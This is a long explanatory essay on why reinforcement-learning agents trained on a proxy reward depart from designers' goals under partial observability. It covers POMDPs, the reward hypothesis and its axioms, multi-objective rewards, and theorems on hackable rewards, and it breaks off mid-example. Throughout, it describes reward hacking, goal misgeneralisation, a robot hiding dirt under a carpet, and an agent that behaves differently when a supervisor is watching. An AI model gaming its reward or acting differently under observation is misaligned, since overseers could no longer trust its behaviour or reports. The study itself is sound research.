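# Why agents trained on a single reward number depart from their designers' goals when part of the world is hidden

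## What are rewards, states and observations, and who sees what?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The designer supplies a reward, a number that is high when things go well and low when they go badly, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to collect as much reward as it can. The designer does not specify what the program should do at each step. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and control robots, and they now use it on language models that answer questions and operate software.

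All of this relies on the reward number measuring what the designer wants. Usually it measures something slightly different, and the difference is easiest to miss when part of the world is hidden. That part may be hidden from the program, from the instrument that produces the reward, or from the person who checks the work. These cases have different consequences, and some standard terms are needed to tell them apart.

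### Agents, environments and returns

The program that makes the decisions is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent takes an *action*, the environment changes and sends back an *observation*, and the agent uses the observation to update its memory before it acts again. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next and how good the result is. In chess, the state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is. For a robot in an office, it includes the furniture, the people, the dirt and the charge left in the battery.

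A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. In a tiny problem, the policy can be a lookup table. In current systems it is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, and an action is a piece of text or a command to a tool.

The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. One run from start to finish, such as a game or a conversation with a chatbot, is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often discount later rewards, which means multiplying each one by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

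G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so finishing sooner is slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode will stop at the next step. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximizing expected return.

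The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which is a tuple (S, A, T, R, P₀, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- P₀ is the probability distribution that supplies the first state.
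- γ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the environment got there. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can always include the relevant history. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains very small examples. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells, loses a point at every step, gains 50 for entering a goal cell, and has at most 100 steps. In most of these worlds the agent observes the whole board, so the observation is the state, which makes them MDPs.

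### Hidden states and beliefs

Most agents outside such toy problems observe much less. A robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, perhaps with noise, and the same image of a door may fit a dozen places that each call for a different action. *Partial observability* means that observations do not determine the state. The standard model for it is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which adds two items to the tuple, giving (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, P₀, γ). The new items are Ω, the set of possible observations, and O, where O(o | s′) is the probability that the agent observes o when the state is s′.

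A single observation no longer settles what to do, so a good policy has to draw on the history. It can do this through a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief assigns to state s. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N

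The sum gives the probability of each possible new state before the observation is taken into account. The factor O(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and N rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In a standard teaching example, a parent cannot observe whether a baby is hungry but can hear whether it cries. Suppose the parent thinks the probability of hunger is 0.125, then doesn't feed the baby for an hour. A hungry baby stays hungry, and a contented one becomes hungry with probability 0.2, so the predicted probability of hunger is now 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.30. If hungry babies cry 80% of the time and contented ones 10%, hearing a cry raises the probability to (0.30 × 0.8) ÷ (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.77. If the baby had stayed quiet, the probability would have fallen to about 0.09.

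The belief contains everything in the history that helps in choosing the next action, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The best policy may then include actions whose only use is to gather information, such as going to look. Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable", so in practice designers feed the policy the last few observations or give it a recurrent network as memory. Such networks often perform well, but they typically do not plan to gather information, since they do not explicitly represent uncertainty.

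### The goal, the reward and what the agent learns

"The agent's objective" can mean at least three things: what the designer wants, what the training process rewards, or what the agent pursues once it has learned. People often speak of these as if they were one thing.

The *intended reward* is the reward function that would express the designer's goal, whether or not anyone can write it down or compute it. Training uses a *proxy reward* in its place. Mathematically, both are functions of the state. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward used in training. Often a person, a program or another model does the judging, and whoever or whatever fills that role is called the *evaluator*.

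The learning algorithm uses rewards to change the policy's parameters, but this doesn't require the trained policy to contain a copy of the reward function, and there may be no reward at all once training ends. We therefore have to examine the agent to find out what goal it has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals by behaviour. It counts a model's behaviour in some setting as consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing that task well there. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or "desire" to reach it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead uses internally represented goals, which would have to be found inside the network. The behavioural definition has fewer requirements and is easier to test.

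*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy and the intended reward that changes which policies score best. Doubling every reward is harmless, for example, because the same policies still score best. Leike and colleagues deliberately built misspecification into their gridworlds. Each world has a reward function for training and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. In one world, a box stands between the agent and the goal cell. The agent can take a longer route that leaves the box movable, or a shorter one that pushes it somewhere it can't be moved back from. The performance function subtracts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner, but the training reward subtracts nothing, so the shorter route earns more in training. The two learning algorithms they tried on the whole set of worlds learned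 to collect the training reward well but, unsurprisingly, did poorly on the performance function wherever the two differed, since they had no mechanism for handling the difference.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent gains proxy reward in a way that lowers the intended reward or fails to serve it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot whose intended reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. The kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, but a simplified proxy reverses that ranking, so the robot cleans the attic and bedroom and leaves the kitchen dirty. In this setting, hacking is possible exactly when there are two sets of rooms that the proxy and the intended reward rank in opposite orders.

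In *goal misgeneralisation*, the proxy and the intended reward agree, but the agent learns a different goal and competently pursues it in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a video-game agent that receives reward if and only if it collects a coin. Throughout training, collecting the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for the end. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent remains competent. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That agent had lost a capability rather than learned the wrong goal.

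These failures can look alike from the outside. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats misspecification as a distinct problem but acknowledges that a flawed proxy that works in training and fails elsewhere can produce much the same behaviour. One agent can also have both problems at once. A rough way to tell them apart is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. If it scores well, the reward was wrong. If it scores badly, as it would for an agent that leaves the coin behind, the reward was right about that case and the agent learned something else.

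### Two questions about visibility

The relevant state is the part of the state that determines how well the agent has done by the designer's standards. Whether the agent observes the relevant state is a separate question from whether the reward depends on it. The reward depends on a part of the state if a change in that part alone can change the reward.

In the usual definition of a POMDP, the reward function R takes the true state as its input, while Ω and O describe only the agent's observations. This makes it easy to overlook the separate question of what information the reward is based on. Amodei and colleagues object that real tasks seldom fit this definition. An office robot is supposed to bring the office into a certain condition, but it can check the result only through an imperfect view of part of the office. A designer without a perfect measure of success then bases the reward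 on a partial one, such as the number of messes the robot sees.

There are four combinations, and all of them turn up in ordinary life:

- **Both see it.** In chess the players see the whole board, and the result depends on nothing else.
- **The reward sees it and the agent does not.** A poker player cannot see the other hands, but at the showdown those hands decide who takes the money.
- **The agent sees it and the reward does not.** An electrician knows that the joints behind the plaster are poor, and the customer pays for a light that comes on. Leike and colleagues have a gridworld of this kind, in which stepping on a certain tile costs points only if a supervisor is present. The agent can tell whether one is.
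- **Neither sees it.** A fishmonger sells oysters that look and smell fresh to a customer who judges them the same way, and neither can detect the bacterium inside.

When the evaluator is a person, the reward can depend only on what that person observes of the state, so a full model needs a set of observations for the evaluator as well as one for the agent. A task can also move between the four boxes, because an agent that can switch off a camera or cover something up can change what information the reward depends on.

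### A cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrate many of the problems they describe with a fictional robot that cleans an office. A much simpler version, in which the robot looks after one room with a carpet, is enough for calculations. The state records whether there is dirt and whether it is on the open floor, where it is visible, or under the carpet, where it is hidden until someone lifts the carpet.

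A clean floor is worth 10 to the owner and a dirty one is worth 0. "Clean" means no dirt anywhere, including under the carpet. Proper cleaning uses time and supplies worth 3. The intended reward is therefore 10 if the floor ends up clean and 0 if not, minus 3 if the robot did the proper cleaning.

The example leaves open who sees the dirt under the carpet so that this can be varied. The robot may have swept the dirt there itself and know about it, or it may have arrived after someone else did and have only a belief about what is underneath. The reward may come from an inspector who lifts the carpet, a camera on the ceiling, or an owner who glances in at the door.

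## Can every goal be written as one number to maximise?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximizing expected return. His wording does not specify whose goals count, what "well thought of" requires, or whether the reward may depend on the whole past or only on the present step.

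Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) later proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximizing reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. In their example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, drive vehicles and persuade people to help. This claim about what an agent will learn is separate from the reward hypothesis, which is about what a reward can express, so a person could accept either and doubt the other.

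Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) deal only with Sutton's hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than answering yes or no.

### Goals as preferences over histories

A *history* is a sequence of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, a policy acting in an environment produces a probability distribution over histories. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation on these distributions, which determines, for any two, whether one is better or they are equally good. The owner of the cleaning robot might prefer a 90% chance of a clean floor to the certainty of a half-clean one. The environment limits which distributions the agent can produce, but is not part of the goal. One policy is better than another if the goal ranks its distribution higher at every history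 length beyond some point.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave four conditions under which such preferences behave like the expected value of a number:

- **Completeness.** For any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
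- **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better. An owner who prefers a clean kitchen to a clean bedroom also prefers a 50% chance of the kitchen to a 50% chance of the bedroom, if a power cut leaves both dirty otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

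A preference relation satisfies all four if and only if some *utility function* u gives each history a number so that the better distribution always has the higher expected utility. The proof constructs u by first giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If the owner is indifferent between a clean bedroom for certain and an even chance of the best or worst outcome, the clean bedroom gets 0.5.

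This already yields a reward of a kind. Let the reward for a new step t after a history h be the change in utility that the step makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t means the history h followed by t. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximizing their expected sum is the same as satisfying the preferences. The problem is that each reward depends on the history h.

Suppose an owner wants the robot to vacuum exactly once a day, in the morning or in the afternoon. Days with one vacuuming have utility 1, and days with none or two have utility 0. Vacuuming in the afternoon then earns 1 if the robot rested in the morning and −1 if it didn't. Whoever computes the reward has to remember what the robot did that morning, and for an arbitrary goal they have to remember everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory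 may be unable to compute such a reward.

### The condition for a reward without memory

Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take a step t (one observation and the action that follows it) and two possible futures, A and B. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

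u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting t in front of both futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but the amount of shrinkage depends on t alone, and the better future can't become the worse one.

The axiom is stated only in terms of preferences. When γ(t) = 1, it requires indifference between two coin tosses. The first gives t followed by A if heads, and B alone if tails. The second gives t followed by B if heads, and A alone if tails. t, A and B are each as likely in one toss as in the other, so the tosses differ only in which future t delays.

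The reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. Then for any continuation h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the discounted return with a discount that may vary from step to step. By the *Markov reward theorem*, a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of this form. The reward is unique apart from its scale. The preferences also determine the discount. A discount of 1 throughout gives a plain total, a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and 0 at certain steps marks the ends of episodes.

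With 10 possible steps and histories 20 steps long, an arbitrary utility function needs up to 10²⁰ numbers, one for each history. A Markov reward with its discounts needs only 20, a reward and a discount for each possible step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already reached a similar result for environments whose state the agent can see. Their first extra axiom, memorylessness, lets the agent ignore the past when it compares futures, which gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, lets the agent optimize each unknown part of a history separately. It sets every multiplier to 1, so the rewards are simply added. Path-obliviousness is stronger still and makes only the starting and final states matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics or diving.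 Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom covers additivity as the case γ = 1, and that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may also exceed 1.

### Goals that break the conditions

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. The paper gives examples of each kind of task that no Markov reward can express.

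One example, which Bowling and colleagues call the steady-state type, has two states and two actions. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. But an agent that takes action 2 in the left state stays there forever, so its choice in the right state has no effect. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore produces the same histories and the same return. The five axioms don't apply to Alice's goal, because it isn't a preference over histories. It violates the assumption that policies with the same distribution of histories are equally good. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because the two policies' histories don't differ. So a designer who cares how a robot would behave in a fire has to give fires some chance of occurring.

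The entailment type is more troublesome, because the goals are ordinary ones. The acceptable policies take different actions in two states, so that choosing action 1 in one state requires action 2 in the other. Vacuuming once a day has this structure if the state records only whether it is morning or afternoon. A Markov reward then gives the day the sum of a morning reward and an afternoon reward, and so

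V(vacuum, rest) + V(rest, vacuum) = V(vacuum, vacuum) + V(rest, rest)

where V is the return. If the two acceptable policies share the highest return, the two policies on the right must have it as well, since neither can exceed it and together they add up to twice as much. The goal violates temporal γ-indifference: resting in the afternoon is better after a morning's vacuuming and worse after a morning's rest, and the axiom doesn't allow the step in front to reverse a preference.

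The designer can solve this problem by adding memory to the state. If the state also records whether the robot has vacuumed today, the reward can be 1 for the first vacuuming and −1 for the second. The same approach works for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. No Markov reward defined on position alone can express this goal, but one defined on a state that also includes the previous direction can penalize every turn.

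Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tested. Each task was a random set of acceptable policies, and they drew 200 per setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. The proportion of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats these failures as a limit of Markov reward as a notation for goals. That reading fits the entailment cases, where adding information to the state fixes the problem.

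#### Limits on averages

Some goals can't be expressed as a single reward, however much memory is added. For example, in a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within limits. This is one standard way to combine several objectives, and Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suspects that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with more than one.

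Suppose the robot should clean as much floor as it can while breaking at most one ornament a day on average. It can work carefully, work fast or stay idle.

| Plan | Average area cleaned (m²) | Average ornaments broken | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | No |
| Coin toss between careful and idle | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss between fast and idle | 5 | 1 | Yes |

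Careful work is better than fast work, because fast work exceeds the limit. If each is mixed with an equal chance of idling, the preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom. The preferences also violate continuity. A coin toss between careful and fast work cleans 8 m² and breaks exactly one ornament on average, so it is better than careful work. Any further chance of fast work puts the plan over the limit and makes it worse than careful work, so no added chance of fast work makes the plan exactly as good as careful work.

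Independence and continuity apply to complete histories, so even a reward that depends on the whole history can't express this goal. The limit applies to an average over all the days that might have happened, and a record of one day does not contain that average. By contrast, a fixed penalty for each ornament after the first would need only a counter in the state. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives a related result for goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. This class includes constrained MDPs, and a fixed reward on states and actions can't express every goal in it.

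Bowling and colleagues regard this as a reason to question the goal. Suppose the coin has landed and the robot is to clean. Whether it should now work fast depends on whether it would have idled had the coin landed the other way. They find it hard to defend a goal that makes the best next action depend on events that didn't happen. But a firm with a thousand robots may have good reason to limit average breakages, since the idle robots offset the fast ones. One answer is that the firm's history covers the whole fleet, and its preferences over fleet histories may well satisfy the axioms. The reward would then have to depend on the fleet's total breakages, which no single robot's state contains.

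#### Penalties on variance

Bowling and colleagues also consider a goal that penalizes risk. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. The designer wants a high average return but subtracts a penalty proportional to its variance. Take a penalty of 3 times the variance:

- An agent that always chooses 1 ends with 1 or 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, so the score is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75.
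- An agent that chooses the opposite of what it just received always ends with 1. The variance is 0 and the score is 1.

The second policy is the best one available, but the agent cannot follow it if its state doesn't record the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it. This works for the choice of policy, because once the state includes the first reward, a designer can reward the opposite choice.

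It does not recover the whole ranking, however, because a variance penalty also breaks independence. If the score is the mean return minus three times its variance, a certain return of 2 scores 2 and a certain return of 1 scores 1. Mixing each with an equal chance of 0 changes the scores to 1 − 3 = −2 and 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which reverses the order. No reward can reproduce this reversal, with or without memory. A designer who wants caution without breaking the axioms can value the square root of the total instead, which needs only a running total in the state.

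### One number or several

The dispute over scalar, or single-number, reward is older than these theorems. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each objective. In an essay for AI safety researchers, they recall that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue against Silver and his co-authors.

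Their technical argument concerns weighted sums, the usual way of turning several objectives into one. Suppose a robot can do a job in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 4 for each, and the third scores 0 for speed and 10 for care. The owner wants the second, balanced option. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on care, the balanced option always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the option the owner wants.

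A weighted sum is only one way to get a single number, though. An owner who values a day by the lower of its two scores gives the balanced option 4 and the extremes 0. This is a valid utility function on histories, and the theory above supplies a reward for it if the state includes both running totals. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that non-linear combinations are possible but object to their drawbacks. To maximize one objective subject to a threshold on another, something outside the agent has to accumulate both scores, and the agent receives no reward until the episode ends. They also report that in their own work on side effects, finding a safe policy on some problems took much more tuning with a single reward than with several.

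Strict priorities are harder to express as one number. If safety comes first and cleaning only breaks ties, any chance of an injury outweighs any amount of cleaning. No gamble between "clean and safe" and "injury" is then exactly as good as "dirty and safe", which violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such *lexicographic* goals. Few owners probably hold these goals literally, since anyone who lets the robot run at all accepts some small risk of injury. Still, a person may want a machine to follow a strict priority because she doesn't trust anyone to decide how much risk a given amount of cleaning justifies.

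Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and food is more valuable to an animal when it is hungry. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is sympathetic to this view but concedes that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed function can combine the drives, and if their weights depend on context, the state can include that context, such as how hungry the animal is. On this account, the exception is a drive that limits an average, like the limit on ornaments.

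Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to combine the rewards into one number. A multi-objective agent still has to choose, so it applies a utility function to its several rewards. Because it keeps them separate, it can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, whereas an agent that has only ever received the total has to learn again from new rewards. Overseers can also inspect the trade-off a multi-objective agent made, though Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that multi-objective methods generally need more computation. The advantages of keeping rewards separate don't refute the reward hypothesis, which concerns what a reward can express at a given time.

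Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximizing a single simple reward without limit is dangerous, and they compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Adding separate rewards for safety would help with harms the designer thought to include, but a harm the designer overlooked would be missing from a vector of rewards just as it would from a single one.

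*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options, one is preferred or they rank equally, but some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds a small bonus, while a person who can't compare them may remain undecided even with the bonus. A reward function can't represent this indecision because it gives each job a number. An agent still has to act, but it could leave such choices to a person if its goal marked them as unresolved.

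Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also cite the Allais paradox against independence. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Replacing an 89% chance of a million with nothing in both options of the first pair gives the second pair, so holding both preferences violates independence. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by arguing that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. That is a fair answer if people regard their choices as mistakes, but a weaker one if they stand by them after seeing the argument. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not propose abandoning reward, but they recommend that designers know what the axioms exclude and remain open to other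 ways of describing goals.

### Whose observations the reward depends on

So far the histories have contained the agent's own observations, so the agent could in principle compute the reward itself. Bowling and colleagues call goals of this kind *subjective goals*, and use *objective goals* for the more usual case, where the goal belongs to a designer who may observe different things. The designer's preferences are over histories of the designer's observations. If those preferences satisfy the five axioms, a reward on the designer's observations expresses them. The designer applies the discounts before sending the number, so the agent receives a reward at each step and adds up the rewards.

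The POMDP of the previous section is a special case. If the designer observes the true state and the agent's actions, the theorem gives the usual reward R(s, a), even though the agent sees only part of the state. The agent may then not be able to observe what its reward depends on. The designer's state can also include extra memory, such as a record of whether the robot has vacuumed today. This memory allows this version to cover many goals that fail the axiom in its simpler form.

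The theorem is less useful to a designer who can't see everything she cares about. An owner who looks in from the door sees the same thing whether the robot removed the dirt or swept it under the carpet. Two policies that differ only in this respect produce the same distribution over her histories, so the framework must rank them equally, as in the steady-state example. She prefers a floor with no dirt under the carpet, but no reward based on what she sees from the door can express that preference. An inspector who lifts the carpet can use a reward that expresses it.

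### From a reward that exists to one that someone can use

The Markov reward theorem proves that a suitable reward exists, but not that anyone can write it down, compute it during training or get an agent to learn from it. In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, the goal is a particular policy that picks one action in each state. A designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes that action and −1 otherwise. This always works, but the designer must know the right action in every state before training begins.

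Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm for constructing the reward and discounts from preferences. It sorts the possible steps from worst to best. For each step, it then searches for the gamble between the worst and best that is exactly as good. For n pairs of observations and actions, the running time grows roughly as n log n. But a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, so n is too large for the algorithm to be practical with even a crude camera. The algorithm also assumes that someone can answer every question about gambles precisely and without contradiction, but no owner can say what chance of a spotless office is exactly as good as one step to the left.

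Abel and colleagues propose a method for finding rewards that express a task in a known environment. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the method calculates how often each one visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then solves a set of linear inequalities for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above the others. The method runs in polynomial time and reports when no such reward exists. If the reward may take only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for it is known.

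The designer must also know the environment's transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may have no reward that is certain to work. Goals that rank histories avoid this difficulty because they are defined without reference to the environment, but only if the designer's preferences take that form.

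The method was tested on a standard teaching example, a four-by-three grid with a goal in one cell and fire in another. The agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. The acceptable policies were two very cautious ones, which never steer towards the fire from a neighbouring cell and rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, quickly found an acceptable policy with the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that matched the acceptable ones slightly less well. The constructed reward had an advantage because it already contained most of the answer. But most people would write the usual reward, and even on this small grid it favoured somewhat different behaviour from what the designers had in mind.

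Learning raises a further problem that neither set of theorems covers. A reward has to guide the agent towards solving the task as well as define it, and a reward that arrives only at the end of a long episode may define the task perfectly but give the agent very little to learn from. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about design. One can describe a squirrel as maximizing a single reward for survival, but the description doesn't help anyone build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. For the cleaning robot, the designer has to decide how many square metres of clean floor are worth one scuff on the wall, and in practice the robot ends up maximizing a reward based on a guess.

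## Why does maximising a nearly right reward go wrong?

An agent that maximises a nearly right reward (a proxy) can do much worse than one that maximises the intended reward, even when nothing is hidden. In all the models below, the agent knows the true state and the reward can depend on any part of it, so any failure comes from the difference between the proxy and the intended reward.

### How different can two rewards safely be?

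Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the intended return. This holds whenever one of the rewards is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order.

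Two non-trivial rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable if the set of policies contains an open set. An open set contains, along with each policy in it, all the policies that are similar enough to it. This condition holds when a designer allows every stochastic policy, since stochastic policies may choose actions with any probabilities.

For example, suppose the cleaning robot can clean thoroughly, clean quickly or stay idle. The intended returns are 7, 4 and 0, and the proxy returns are 7, 5 and 0. Both put the three plans in the same order. But a robot that cleans thoroughly with probability 0.65 and otherwise stays idle has an expected return of 4.55 under both rewards. This is more than the return from quick cleaning under the intended reward (4), but less than its return under the proxy (5).

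A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of these frequencies along which the return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room to make that change.

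The theorem doesn't imply that the loss is large or that training will produce it. In the example, thorough cleaning is the best plan under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues note that a designer might not care about hackability among policies with low proxy returns, because a good learning algorithm wouldn't settle on them. They say the same might be true of very random policies if the algorithm always ends up with a nearly deterministic one.

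Restricting the policies to a finite set allows exceptions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem. For any reward and any finite set of policies whose visit frequencies don't all lie on one line, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. If the robot must choose one of its three plans outright, a proxy with returns 7, 7 and 0 is such a reward, because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Unhackability alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, since this proxy ties thorough and quick cleaning and the robot may choose quick cleaning.

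The condition about a line excludes sets such as thorough cleaning, idling and a coin toss between them. Under any reward, the coin toss scores exactly halfway between the other two, so two non-trivial rewards must rank the three options in either the same order or the opposite order. The same 2026 paper extends the impossibility theorem to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, but finds no counterpart to the finite-set exception for these agents.

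*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition of hackability particularly strict. One of its proofs compares only the best policy for the proxy with a known reference policy. This narrower comparison is closer to what a designer needs to know, which is whether training made things worse, and the result depends on how the proxy is wrong.

### Leaving out something that matters

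Many proxies measure some of the things that matter and omit the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives the agent a reward that depends on only some of them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which maximising any such proxy indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

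In their model, resources are limited, which connects the measured attributes to the omitted ones. Suppose a robot has 10 hours a day to divide between cleaning and looking after the owner's plants. The owner's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each task, but the proxy counts only the cleaning.

| Hours cleaning | Hours on plants | Hours unused | Owner's utility |
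|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 0 | −4.61 |

At first the robot uses its spare hours, so the proxy and the owner's utility rise together. A designer who checked the robot at this stage would see a proxy that worked. Once the spare hours run out, the robot can clean more only by neglecting the plants. If cleaning used nothing the plants needed, leaving them out of the proxy would never reverse the gains.

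The logarithm also matters, because it makes the harm from neglect unlimited. With square roots instead, the best split has a utility of 4.47 and the worst 3.16, so the harm is limited. The claim that utility can become "arbitrarily low" therefore depends on the person's preferences as well as on the optimization. Unlimited harm is a more realistic assumption for her need for oxygen than for her fondness for houseplants.

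Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that outcomes can improve if the reward refers to the full state or if the person updates the proxy over time. For example, if an owner notices the plants wilting before they die, she can add them to the reward.

### Rewarding a step on the way

A proxy can also reward too much. To help an agent learn, designers often reward progress towards a goal as well as reaching it. Chess is one of the few tasks where the two are easy to keep apart. Van Roy (2025) points out in his lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win, so a designer can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

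Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example in which a slight confusion of the two leads to the worst possible behaviour. It has three states:

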